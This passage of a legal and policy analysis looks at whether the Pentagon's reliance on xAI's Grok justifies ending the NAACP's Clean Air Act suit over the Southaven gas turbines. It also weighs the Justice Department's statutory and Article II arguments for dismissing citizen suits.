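Changing models could still cause problems. Staff may have built tools around Grok's behavior, and another model might make different mistakes that they would have to learn to catch. The unnamed features could also be very important. With only three certified providers, losing one would leave the military more exposed if another had an outage or a dispute with the government. This makes Grok valuable to the Pentagon, but the public evidence does not show that it is indispensable.

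### Where does the military's Grok run?

The public evidence is weakest on where the Grok Gov Model runs. The June motion does not identify the computers that run it, and their location does not appear to be public. If they are outside Colossus 2, the military could keep using the current version after a shutdown.

There is some reason to think they are. Companies need a lot of computing power to train a new AI model, but the finished model is a set of files they can copy to other computers. The military keeps its secret and top-secret networks separate from the public internet, so a model on those networks has to run on computers approved to handle classified data. xAI could have set aside an approved area at Colossus 2, but a commercial data center built to train models and serve the public would be an unusual place for one.

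The amount of classified use is also small for a large data center. Terrill reports from the declaration that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models read and write) a day on the top-secret network. Stanley compared this number to as many as 6 million pages. Two billion tokens a day is about 23,000 a second. As a rough estimate, a few dozen modern AI servers could handle that load with less than a megawatt of electricity, while the average turbine at Southaven can produce about 25 megawatts.

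That estimate leaves out the secret network and unclassified use, and a daily average doesn't show peak demand. But Stanley's figure covers all of Maven's top-secret AI use, so Grok's share may be smaller. Even if the total were many times higher, running the current model for the military would probably take only a small part of Colossus 2.

xAI made a much broader claim in October. If the NAACP won its preliminary injunction, the company told the Fifth Circuit, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". It said that hundreds of millions of users of Grok and other companies' models would feel the effects of a sudden power loss, and that it would lose billions of dollars. Those could be serious commercial harms. But xAI was describing Grok as a whole, and the public version could fail while a separate military copy kept running.

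A complete failure is also less likely because of Colossus 1, which had permitted turbines and grid power by the end of summer 2025. Terrill describes the Southaven plant as powering both data centers, so Colossus 1 may now get some of its electricity from there. If Colossus 1 has kept its earlier supplies, xAI would still have a working data center after a shutdown, although the company may have committed that capacity to other work.

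### Does Colossus 2 need the temporary turbines?

xAI probably needs at least some of the turbines for now. It kept adding them until July 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if it had enough other power. The delays to the permanent plant also suggest that it still needs them.

But xAI itself says this need is temporary, and the state requires the last turbines to be gone by July 2027. xAI could consistently argue that it needs the turbines today but will not need them next year. The security risk would then last only until the permanent plant could take over, and the government would have to show what could go wrong in those months.

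The size of the risk depends on figures missing from the June motion, including how much power Colossus 2 uses and how much the permanent plant can already supply. At its peak in July, the temporary fleet had considerably more capacity than the permanent plant meant to replace it. Part of the fleet may therefore be backup, in which case xAI could lose some turbines without losing any computing.

The order the NAACP wants would also last only until the turbines had permits and pollution controls. xAI could be without the turbines for months while it got the permits and installed catalysts, and it might prefer to wait for the permanent plant.

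Grid power probably could not replace the turbines at short notice, because large connections take a long time. xAI also has large Tesla batteries at its data center, but these can cover only a brief interruption before they need recharging from another source. xAI lacks an immediate alternative partly because it chose to build Colossus 2 before its permanent power was ready. That may affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but if the military really did depend on the turbines, losing them would be just as dangerous.

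### Could xAI or the Pentagon find other computing?

xAI already provides computing to its competitors. Google and Anthropic have signed agreements worth billions of dollars to rent capacity from Musk's company, RT reports. The company's October brief supports part of this account. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI told the court that its Southaven facilities run Grok and also "support other frontier SI models, like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini". SI is xAI's abbreviation for "super intelligence".

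If power ran short, xAI could in principle serve the military first and cut back service to commercial customers. That might mean breaking contracts, and the public record does not show how much capacity those customers use or whether xAI can reclaim it. Still, renting computing to competitors is hard to reconcile with the idea that xAI has no computing capacity to spare for the Pentagon.

The government could also use the rentals to argue in reply that a shutdown might affect more than one military supplier at once, since Anthropic and Google have Pentagon contracts too. This would undermine the suggestion that Claude or Gemini could simply replace Grok. But the argument would matter only if the military's versions of those models, or their upgrades, depended on the Southaven facilities. As with Grok, there is no public evidence that they do.

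The Pentagon plans to build its own computing capacity. Stanley told Congress about national centers of at least 100 megawatts each, beside power plants on military bases and large enough to train the biggest AI models on classified data. Regional centers of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models to particular areas of the world. Portable units of up to 1 megawatt would travel with troops and work without any outside connection. The portable units' low power use is consistent with the estimate that running a finished model takes far less power than training one.

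Most of this is still a plan, so it cannot replace Colossus 2 today. Stanley said that while the Pentagon builds, it is using industry's "compute capacity that is already available today". This supports the government's point that commercial data centers matter to defense. Stanley also told Congress that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He presented those attacks as a reason to invest in more infrastructure, but they are also a reason for the military not to depend on any single data center.

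### The argument about future upgrades

The government's best reply is that even if the current Grok Gov Model runs elsewhere, its successors will need Colossus 2. The military's version derives from xAI's commercial models, so improving it depends on xAI first training a better commercial model. Because training requires far more computing than ordinary use, a company that lost much of its electricity could keep its existing model running and still fall behind on the next one. Stanley wrote that if xAI could not keep improving Grok, the Pentagon's ability to "keep pace with adversaries" would suffer.

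He is right that old models lose value quickly when competitors keep releasing better ones. Military demand can also rise suddenly. Stanley told Congress that daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold during the Iran war and the number of users fourfold. A supplier without spare capacity might not be able to meet another increase like that, and attacks on data centers would make spare capacity even more useful.

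But this claim is about slower future progress, which is much less urgent than losing a targeting tool during a war. The June motion does not specify how much reserve capacity the Pentagon needs from xAI, when it expects the next upgrade, or how long a shutdown would delay it. A delay of a few weeks might hardly matter, but a year's delay could leave the military with a clearly inferior version of Grok. Even then, the other two certified providers would presumably keep improving their models.

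xAI cannot train Grok on computing capacity it rents to Anthropic or Google. If the company can spare that capacity, a shortage of reserve capacity is partly a business decision. xAI could answer that rental income pays for its expansion, and that it might build less without those customers.

Stanley may have better evidence that he cannot discuss publicly, and he could not be expected to describe how Grok chooses or checks targets. But the missing facts about Colossus 2 are mostly less sensitive. The government could state whether the Grok Gov Model runs there and how many months of training would be lost in a shutdown without revealing anything about military operations. If some of those details are classified, the government could ask to show them to the judge in private.

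## Does the Clean Air Act let the government end a citizen's lawsuit?

The government wanted the NAACP's lawsuit dismissed for national security reasons, but its legal argument did not depend on them. In the June motion, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that its reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case". Most news reports led with the military's use of Grok and left this out. The department claimed that the federal government may end any citizen suit under the Clean Air Act for any reason, and that a judge may not examine the reason. Under that argument, the government could also end a suit against a cement plant with no military customers.

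Brown rejected the claim on 19 October. The department had reached its conclusion in four steps:

1. The act gives the government an unconditional right to intervene in a citizen suit.
2. Anyone who intervenes as of right has the same status as an original party, which here means a plaintiff.
3. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant has filed an answer or asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). xAI had done neither.
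4. The government may therefore dismiss the whole case, including the NAACP's claims, over the NAACP's objection.

Most of this is ordinary court procedure. The real dispute is over the conclusion.

### Who may join the suit

The act gives EPA's administrator the right to intervene. In the June motion, the department left the administrator out of its quotation of the clause and wrote "the United States" instead. The NAACP objected that only the administrator could use the right, and asked Brown to strike the government's request. MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026) reports that the department replied on 7 July, calling the NAACP's request "woefully short" of the standard for striking a filing.

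Zeldin's support for the motion, which Kanu and Wittenberg reported the next day, dealt with most of the objection. Brown held that the administrator may intervene, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). But in her order, which Earthjustice quoted, she called what the government could do after joining "another matter".

### From joining a case to ending it

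The department relied on two older Fifth Circuit decisions. In *Marcaida v. Rascoe* (1978), the court gave an intervenor the status of an original party. In *Donovan v. Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers* (1983), it discussed the procedural rights that come with fully litigating a case. These decisions help the government if it wants to file motions, question witnesses or appeal.

The rights of an original party don't help the government much in ending other people's claims. The NAACP is an original party too, so equal status gives neither control over the other. When several plaintiffs sue together and one drops out, the others normally carry on. Rule 41 would have let the government withdraw its own claims, but in June it had none and wanted to join as a plaintiff without accusing xAI of anything.

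The department also asked Brown to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which would have stopped the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. It made this request under a part of Rule 41 that plaintiffs normally use to drop their own cases, which they can usually refile later.

The department claimed this power under the Clean Air Act specifically, not for every intervenor. It argued that Congress let the government join citizen suits to protect federal policy from private plaintiffs with other aims, so the government's procedural rights "must be interpreted to include the right to dismiss". Rule 41 supplies a method of dismissal, but the power to use it against the NAACP has to come from the Act.

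This method may also no longer be available. Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss on 30 October, and xAI would normally have had 14 days after that to file its answer. Once a defendant answers, a plaintiff can drop the case only if every party agrees or the judge allows it. The government can argue that it asked in time, but a new request on the same basis would probably come too late.

### *Gwaltney* and the government's leading role

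The department argued that the act gives it this power because EPA and the states are the main enforcers and citizens only fill gaps. It pointed to the government's rights to receive notice and a copy of the complaint, to join the case, and to review a proposed settlement. In 1985, the Fifth Circuit had read similar provisions of the Clean Water Act as evidence of the "central importance" of federal officials.

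These rights all give the government information or a chance to be heard, but not control over the outcome. Two passages the department itself quotes describe the government trying to persuade a judge, which it would have little need to do if it could simply end the case. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court wrote that an administration opposed to a citizen suit could intervene to bring its "views to the attention of the court". According to a 1985 statement in the Congressional Record, the government could "point out to a court" when a ruling would conflict with its enforcement program.

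The department relied most on *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation*, the 1987 Supreme Court decision that described citizen suits as a supplement to government enforcement. The case concerned a Virginia meatpacking plant that had discharged more pollution into a river than its permit allowed. The Court held that citizens could not sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that were entirely in the past.

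The Court reasoned in part from an example in which EPA finds a company breaking the law and orders it to comply, but agrees not to seek penalties. If citizens could later sue for the penalties that EPA "chose to forgo", the Court said, they would greatly reduce EPA's freedom to enforce the law in the public interest. The citizens' role would change from "interstitial", or gap-filling, to "intrusive".

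In the example, EPA had found a violation and obtained compliance through a bargain that a citizen suit could undo. The Southaven case differs because EPA had made no bargain with xAI for the NAACP to undo.

The department argued that this difference made its case stronger. It wrote that it had decided neither a penalty nor an order against the turbines would serve the public interest, not just that enforcement should be gentler than the NAACP wanted. This argument has some force, because a citizen who sues after the government has decided to do nothing overrides its judgment at least as much as one who asks for a larger fine. But the Court in *Gwaltney* was worried about citizens interfering with enforcement. If a decision to do nothing also counts as enforcement, citizens can sue only when the government hasn't considered the matter or doesn't object.

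The department accepted that result. It quoted Fifth Circuit judge Edith Jones, who wrote in 2024 that the act authorizes citizen suits "only with the consent of governing authorities". This is the most direct support in the June motion for the department's reading, but it comes from a footnote in a dissent, so it does not bind Brown.

The department also cited decisions in which appeals courts had deferred to the government:

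- In *Environmental Conservation Organization v. City of Dallas* (2008), the Fifth Circuit ended a citizen suit because EPA had brought about compliance after the citizens sued.
- In *Ellis v. Gallatin Steel* (2004), the Sixth Circuit refused to let citizens seek stricter measures than EPA had obtained.
- In *EPA v. City of Green Forest* (1990), the Eighth Circuit held that an EPA settlement blocked citizens' claims even though the citizens had sued first.
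- In *Karr v. Hefner* (2007), the Tenth Circuit wrote that a diligent prosecution need not "be far-reaching or zealous".

In each of these cases, the government had taken some action against the polluter. The decisions suggest that EPA could have blocked much of the NAACP's suit by bringing its own enforcement case, even a fairly lenient one, but they do not establish that EPA can block a suit just by objecting to it.

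### Did the government "fail" to enforce the law?

The NAACP had argued that citizen suits exist for situations where officials decline to act. The department replied that this "gets things backwards". It quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Gwaltney* that citizen suits are proper only if agencies "fail to exercise their enforcement responsibility", and emphasized the word "fail". In the department's view, neither the federal government nor Mississippi had failed to do its job, because the federal government had considered the NAACP's suit and found it contrary to the public interest, and Mississippi had considered the turbines and found that they needed no permits.

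The national security claims help the statutory argument only on this point, as evidence that the government made a considered decision rather than ignoring a complaint. But the department also insisted that a judge may not review its reasons. A judge who accepted both arguments could not tell a serious decision from a favor to a well-connected company.

Brown read the act differently, writing that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce it "for whatever reason" (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). She added that EPA's position as a primary enforcer does not give the federal government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation". Congress created citizen suits because government enforcement was weak, which fits her reading better than the government's.

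The department also had some support from that history. It quoted a 1970 Senate report's discussion of citizen suits brought where an agency "had not initiated abatement proceedings". According to the report, courts would consider such a suit in light of what the agency had done and might dismiss it. This suggests that an agency could sometimes defeat a citizen suit without going to court itself. But under the report's approach a judge would weigh the agency's action before deciding, while the department wanted Brown to dismiss the case without weighing anything.

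### *Heckler v. Chaney* and the decision not to enforce

The department's claim that judges may not examine its reasons rests largely on *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had not approved them for that purpose. The agency declined, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that such a decision involves a "complicated balancing" of factors that the agency understands better than a judge, including how a case fits its overall policies.

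The NAACP is suing xAI directly, under a provision that authorizes it to do so. *Heckler* would be a serious obstacle if the NAACP had instead asked Brown to make EPA sue xAI. EPA's decision to stay out of enforcement stands whether the NAACP wins or loses, and Brown doesn't need to decide whether that decision was wise. The Supreme Court also said in *Heckler* that Congress can limit an agency's discretion over enforcement.

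The department answered that citizens would still use "federal enforcement machinery", because any penalties go to the Treasury. It took a similar phrase from *Dubois v. Thomas* (1987), in which the Eighth Circuit refused to let citizens "commandeer" that machinery. That case has the same limitation as *Heckler*, because the citizens were trying to force EPA itself to investigate and act.

The point about penalties is stronger. The money would belong to the United States, except for up to $100,000 that a court may direct to projects benefiting public health or the environment, so it is reasonable to think the government should have some say over whether anyone collects it. But the NAACP also wants an order to stop the turbines, which would not bring the government any money.

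The department answered that a right to dismiss covers the entire action, so there was "no plausible basis" for treating penalties and orders differently. This assumes that the government has a right to dismiss, which the department needed to prove. Even if the government's interest in the money justified some control over the penalty claims, that interest would not by itself let the government stop residents from seeking orders for cleaner air.

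### *Polansky* and the False Claims Act

*United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) was the department's best example of the government ending a case a private person had started. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare, the federal health insurance program. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of any money recovered. The government at first left the case to him, but years later it joined and asked for dismissal. The Supreme Court held that the government could have the case dismissed over his objection.

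The department can therefore intervene in a False Claims Act lawsuit and then dismiss it under Rule 41. But Congress wrote the power to dismiss into that law. Those lawsuits also differ from citizen suits under the Clean Air Act in other ways that affect who should control them.

| | False Claims Act | Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| In whose name does the private person sue? | The United States' | Their own |
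| Whose injury is the case about? | The government's financial loss | An injury to the plaintiff, such as exposure to polluted air |
| Who gets the money? | The Treasury, with a share for the person who sued | The Treasury, with a limited exception for health and environmental projects |
| May the government join? | Yes | Yes, through EPA's administrator |
| Does the law expressly let the government dismiss the case over the private person's objection? | Yes, after notice and a chance for a hearing | No |

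*DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explained that a victory for the Justice Department would create an implied power to end citizen suits, similar to the express power in the False Claims Act. That power makes sense in False Claims Act cases, which concern the government's own money and are brought in its name, but the NAACP is suing over injuries to its own members.

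The department acknowledged the difference in a footnote, writing that the False Claims Act "expressly retains" the government's ability to take control of a private person's case. It was arguing that courts should read a similar power into the Clean Air Act because private enforcement without such control raises constitutional doubts under Article II. The more natural inference is that Congress knew how to give the government this power and chose not to in the Clean Air Act. Congress had adopted the False Claims Act's current dismissal provision in 1986, only four years before it revised the Clean Air Act's rules on citizen suits.

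The department also quoted *Polansky* as saying that a judge has "no adjudicatory role" when Rule 41 entitles someone to a dismissal. That quote comes from a footnote about dismissals early in a case. *Polansky* itself was much further along, so the government needed a judge's approval. The Supreme Court told judges to grant such requests in nearly all cases, so there is good reason to expect deference under the False Claims Act. But that act still entitles the person who sued to notice and a chance for a hearing. The implied power the department claimed under the Clean Air Act would have had fewer safeguards than the express power the department modeled it on.

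### The one way to displace a citizen suit

Under the diligent-prosecution bar, the government can block a citizen suit by bringing its own, but neither EPA nor Mississippi has sued xAI. Moltzen reported that Brown treated the bar as the only way Congress had specified for government enforcement to displace a citizen suit.

When Congress spells out one exception, courts often infer that it did not intend others. The inference is particularly strong here because a general power to dismiss would leave little purpose for the bar on citizen suits when the government is already suing the polluter. If EPA could end a citizen suit by filing a motion, it would rarely need to spend years suing the polluter to get the same result.

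The bar is also narrower than the power the department claimed. It covers suits over emission standards, but not the NAACP's claim about building a major plant without a permit. So even if EPA had sued xAI during the 60-day notice period, the bar would not have stopped the entire case. It would be odd for Congress to set conditions on this limited power while giving the government an unlimited one without saying so.

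The department argued that the bar "reinforces, rather than divests" the government's discretion. In its view, Congress wanted to let the government decide how to respond to a violation, including by choosing not to enforce the law at all. The department also objected that EPA could use the bar to stop a suit it considers harmful only by accusing xAI of breaking the law and then prosecuting the company in earnest.

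That objection is fair, since the bar is useless to an administration that wants no enforcement. But Congress appears to have intended that officials could take over enforcement only by doing the work themselves, and that citizens could otherwise continue. Whether the Constitution allows Congress to limit the president in this way is a separate question.

### What Brown decided on 19 October

Moltzen reported that Brown held the government's national security rationale irrelevant to the June motion. This follows from the department's own position. The government would need no security reason to use a power to dismiss if the act gave it one, and having such a reason cannot create that power. Brown therefore did not have to decide whether the military depends on Grok, or whether a shutdown at Southaven would disrupt its work. She did not find the Pentagon's claims false or exaggerated, and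 the ruling does not prevent anyone from raising them in the dispute over a preliminary injunction.

Brown also considered an amendment that Congress rejected in 1990. It would have let EPA's administrator, after joining a citizen suit, take over the claims for civil penalties and end the citizen's own penalty claims. The NAACP could argue that nobody would have proposed this power if the administrator already had it. Brown gave the amendment limited weight, writing that at most it showed that some members of Congress at the time believed the law did not let the administrator end a citizen's claim.

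Her caution was sensible, because legislators reject proposals for many reasons, including that they consider them unnecessary. But the amendment's details weaken the government's argument more than its rejection does. The amendment applied only to penalties, so citizens could still have asked a court to stop the pollution. Its sponsors evidently thought there was a workable distinction between penalties and court orders, while the department said there was no plausible basis for one. In 2026 the department claimed a much broader power than the one Congress declined to grant in 1990.

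The department also relied on the principle that when a law has two plausible meanings and one would raise serious constitutional problems, courts generally choose the other. It said that letting the NAACP continue its suit over the government's objection would raise such problems under Article II. But Brown found no "fairly possible" interpretation of the act that included a right to dismiss, and wrote that she did not share the department's "serious constitutional doubts", according to Earthjustice.

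Her first answer would be enough by itself. A court can use the principle to choose between plausible readings of a statute, but not to add a power that the text cannot support. A higher court more sympathetic to the Article II argument would still have to find a plausible basis for dismissal in the act, or hold the citizen-suit provision unconstitutional as applied to a case like this one.

Brown's reading of the statute is considerably stronger than the government's. Congress wrote detailed rules about notice, intervention, settlements and competing government lawsuits, and none of them provides for dismissal at the government's request. But Brown is a single trial judge, and other federal courts don't have to follow her decision. In August, Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* had described the law as unsettled. The firm said a ruling for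 the NAACP would confirm that regulators' inaction does not necessarily prevent a private lawsuit, even when a state agency has approved the project.

### The appeal and the crossclaim

In May, the government told Brown that it was considering intervening in the case, and she gave it until 15 June. In a telephone conference in August, she said that she intended to refuse dismissal, but she did not issue a written ruling. The government then asked her either to let it join or to pause the case so that it could appeal, Moltzen (2026) reported on 3 September in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*.

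The Dispute Index reports that the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit on 18 September, before Brown had ruled on its request. It argued that the lack of a ruling was a "constructive denial", meaning that she had in effect refused by not deciding. It also asked the appeals court to pause the NAACP's lawsuit in the meantime, and xAI filed a brief in support on 12 October.

The government had some reason for impatience, because it had waited three months and the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction was still pending. If Brown had granted that request before ruling on the June motion, xAI might have had to switch off the turbines before the government had an order it could appeal. But Brown had not yet made a decision for an appeals court to review, and the Fifth Circuit refused a pause for that reason, according to Earthjustice. Abre' Conner, the NAACP's director of environmental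 and climate justice, called the appeal an attempted "end run". In her order of 19 October, Brown also held that the appeal was premature, because her remarks during the conference were not a ruling.

The Fifth Circuit's refusal therefore says nothing about whether the government can end a citizen suit. It left that question open.

Brown's order also gave the government until 23 October to submit a pleading if it wanted to take part. Rule 24(c) requires anyone who asks to join a lawsuit to file a pleading that sets out a claim or defense, and the government had filed only its motion.

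The government met the deadline by filing a crossclaim, a claim against a party on the same side of a lawsuit. The government, which had joined as a plaintiff, sued its fellow plaintiffs, the NAACP and its Mississippi conference. It asked Brown to declare that the right to intervene includes a right to dismiss, and that the NAACP's suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", as Bot Mutiny quoted the filing. The government also asked for its costs.

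Brown had answered the same question four days earlier, so the government probably filed its crossclaim to preserve the issue for appeal rather than to change her mind. Federal appeals courts usually hear a case only after a final judgment, and an order that lets a lawsuit continue is not final. A formal ruling against the government on its crossclaim could give it a clearer route to the Fifth Circuit. The government may also argue that it can appeal the 19 October order immediately.

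A week after the crossclaim, Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit, as Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reported. According to Bot Mutiny, she held that the NAACP had "statutory standing", meaning that the act authorizes it to sue. She also rejected xAI's version of the Article II argument, so she is unlikely to grant the declaration the government seeks. The plaintiffs' case page listed no ruling on the crossclaim as of 22 November.

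The government may do better on appeal. Seven other Fifth Circuit judges joined the 2024 dissent in which Jones wrote that citizens need the government's consent to sue. But their objections were mostly constitutional, and the government had not tried to dismiss a citizen's claims in that case.

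## Does the Constitution let the president block private enforcement?

Brown found no power in the Clean Air Act to end the NAACP's suit. The government's Article II argument is that the Constitution itself gives the president that power, so Congress cannot take it away, whatever the act says. No court had ever adopted this argument when the government made it in June, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. Brown also rejected it, but several appeals judges and Supreme Court justices have taken it seriously.

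### The president's power not to enforce

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president and requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The U.S. Department of Justice reads these two clauses together as giving the president all federal power to enforce the law, including the choice not to act on a violation. On that reading, a private group that seeks penalties over the president's objection is using a power that belongs to the president.

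The Supreme Court has given this reading some support. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it held that Congress could not appoint the members of an agency that sued people for breaking election law, because such lawsuits are part of executing the law. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court described the president's authority over prosecutions as "conclusive and preclusive", meaning that the other branches cannot override it. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, also wrote in 2013 that Congress may not order the president to prosecute a particular kind of offender.

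All three concern what federal officials do. The NAACP's suit does not require any official to investigate, sue or spend money. The government therefore has to show that a president's freedom not to act includes a right to stop an injured person from acting. The clause on faithful execution is an awkward basis for that claim. Steve Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, pointed out in June that the department never argued that xAI was obeying the law. The department could answer that no administration can pursue every violation, so executing the laws faithfully has to include choosing which ones to pursue. That argument supports the government's own inaction better than it supports blocking the NAACP's suit.

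### Why it matters who gets the money

The department's argument is strongest on civil penalties, because nearly all the money goes to the Treasury. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court called seeking such penalties for the United States "a quintessentially executive power". The department says that a payment to the Treasury is at most remotely connected to the injury of someone who lives near the turbines.

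The department accepts that Congress may let injured people enforce other federal laws. A worker who sues under the Civil Rights Act can win back a job and lost wages, and a business that sues under antitrust law can collect three times its losses. The department says these suits rarely raise an Article II problem because they offer "highly personalized relief", even where Congress also wanted them to supplement government enforcement.

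The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't cover all of the NAACP's case. An order to shut off the turbines would stop the exhaust that reaches its members' homes, which is about as personal as relief from air pollution can be. Antitrust awards are also a difficult example for the government, because two-thirds of the money exceeds what the plaintiff lost and serves to punish and deter. If the objection is that the Treasury receives the penalty, Congress could direct the money to the neighbors instead, but that would give the president no more control than before.

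An Article II ruling might therefore remove only the penalties. When part of a law is unconstitutional, courts usually keep the rest if it can work alone. Citizen suits under the Clean Air Act worked without penalties from 1970, when Congress let citizens seek court orders, until 1990, when it added penalties. After such a ruling, the NAACP could still ask for a shutdown, which the Pentagon says would harm it.

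Critics think the theory would probably extend beyond pollution law. E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* reported that the theory was expected to reach antitrust and civil rights laws. Vladeck lists workers, whistleblowers and fair-housing groups among those who could lose their right to sue. Under the department's own distinction, a worker could still sue for back pay. A fair-housing organization suing to end a landlord's discriminatory policy seems more likely to lose that right, because the court order would mostly benefit other people.

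### How xAI's argument goes further

The government objects to citizen suits that continue against its wishes. Under its theory, a suit that the administration supports or ignores can go ahead. The June motion asked Brown to avoid the constitutional problem by reading a right of dismissal into the citizen-suit provision, not to strike the provision down.

xAI attacked the provision itself. In its own motion to dismiss, the company argued that the provision is invalid because it "vests federal law enforcement authority outside of the executive branch", as quoted by Wittenberg (2026), in *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. On this view the president's consent makes no difference, and even a citizen suit that the government welcomed would have to fail. So would a suit that asked only for a court order.

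xAI also relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. Two Supreme Court cases set its basic outline, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners, fix wages and hours for the whole industry. Some companies could thus impose rules on their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a new coal law under which private boards only proposed prices and a federal commission supervised them.

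The NAACP has much less power than the coal producers had. It cannot write a pollution rule, find xAI liable or collect a fine. EPA and Mississippi wrote the rules, and a judge decides whether xAI broke them and what the remedy should be. The NAACP does choose whom to sue and what to ask for, and no official supervises those choices.

A horse racing case makes this argument less far-fetched in the Fifth Circuit. A 2020 law lets a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, help the Federal Trade Commission enforce racing rules. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this violated the doctrine, and the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed under the previous administration, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In June 2025 the justices set the ruling aside and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider. The racing body can investigate people and impose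 sanctions itself, which the NAACP cannot do. But the Fifth Circuit had applied the doctrine to enforcement as well as rulemaking, as xAI's argument requires.

### What the Supreme Court left open in *Laidlaw*

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) is the most important precedent for both sides. The operator of a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina had repeatedly discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. Environmental groups sued under the Clean Water Act, and the trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800 but did not order the company to change anything. The company argued that the groups had no stake in a penalty paid to the Treasury.

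Seven of the nine justices disagreed, holding that a penalty can help the people a polluter has injured by discouraging the polluter from doing the same again. The ruling concerned Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to disputes in which the plaintiff has something real to gain. It did not decide whether the president must control such suits.

Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but wrote in a short separate opinion that private suits for public fines raise "difficult and fundamental questions" under Article II. He wanted to leave those questions for a later case because nobody had properly argued them.

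Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. He compared a group that sues for penalties to "a self-appointed mini-EPA" and complained that officials could stop it only by suing the polluter themselves, which left them no way to decide that a violation deserved no lawsuit at all. The Trump administration says it is in this position at Southaven. But Scalia, like the majority, expressly left the Article II question undecided, so his dissent does not declare citizen suits unconstitutional.

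*Laidlaw* still weakens the government's argument. If penalties protect the plaintiffs by deterring further pollution, it is harder to describe them as a matter for the government alone. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that the holding binds Brown, but urged her not to extend it to Article II and reserved the right to ask a higher court to overrule it. In *Laidlaw* itself, the department had supported the environmental groups.

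### Whistleblower suits and the *Riley* decision

The Fifth Circuit came closer to the question in *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital* (2001). Joyce Riley, a nurse, sued a Houston hospital under the False Claims Act for allegedly defrauding federal health programs, and the government chose not to take over her case. A three-judge panel held that letting her continue alone violated Article II. The full court reversed that decision, writing that Article II does not make litigation by the executive "the exclusive means of enforcing federal law".

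That sentence is a serious problem for xAI. Riley sued in the government's name over the government's losses, so her suit was more arguably an exercise of executive power than the NAACP's is. The full Fifth Circuit decided *Riley*, so the court's three-judge panels have to follow it.

The government can distinguish *Riley* in two ways, and both have some merit. First, the judges in *Riley* gave weight to history. The first Congresses passed laws that let private informers sue over offenses and keep part of the fine, and the department says that nobody has found a similar tradition of private suits for fines that go only to the Treasury. Second, the judges pointed out how much control the government keeps over a whistleblower's case, including the express power to end it. The Clean Air Act lacks that express power.

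The historical point is less damaging than it looks. An informer in the 1790s often had no injury and sued for the money, while a citizen suing under the Clean Air Act must have suffered or face a real injury. It would be strange if the Constitution allowed a suit by an unharmed stranger who profits from the fine but forbade one by an injured neighbor who does not. The NAACP also drew on older law. In July it told Brown that Congress had built on "common-law antecedents", in the words of MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026). For centuries, courts let a person who suffered special harm from a public nuisance sue to stop it without waiting for an official. A suit for an order against the turbines therefore has old precedents, although combining a neighbor's injury with a fine owed to the government is newer.

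The department's second point, about control, is harder for the NAACP to answer. If *Riley* depends on the government's power to end a case, the constitutional defense of citizen suits is weaker than that of whistleblower suits.

### How the Fifth Circuit divided over ExxonMobil

In *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil*, two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil under the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision over its refinery complex in Baytown, Texas. Over eight years the company had reported more than 16,000 days of violations, according to Vladeck, and the state had responded with small penalties. The suit led to a penalty of $14.25 million, a record for a citizen suit. The full Fifth Circuit left the penalty in place in December 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear ExxonMobil's appeal six months later.

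Seven judges found no Article II problem. Edith Jones and the seven colleagues who joined her dissent expressed concern in a footnote that citizen suits have the "potential to usurp" the executive's main role in prosecution. The penalty survived even though these eight judges dissented, so at least one other judge must have voted to uphold it without joining the seven who found no problem. That vote does not show what the judge thought about Article II.

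Jones's dissent was mostly about standing, in particular whether the groups had connected each violation with an injury to one of their members. Judges who joined it may have agreed with that argument and paid little attention to the footnote, so the eight judges can't all be counted as votes to strike down the law.

Judge Eugene Davis, writing for the seven judges, gave three reasons: Congress had set clear limits on what citizens could do, it had wanted citizens to enforce the act, and the United States supported the suit against ExxonMobil. The third reason does not apply at Southaven, where the government opposes the suit, and the U.S. Department of Justice emphasized that difference.

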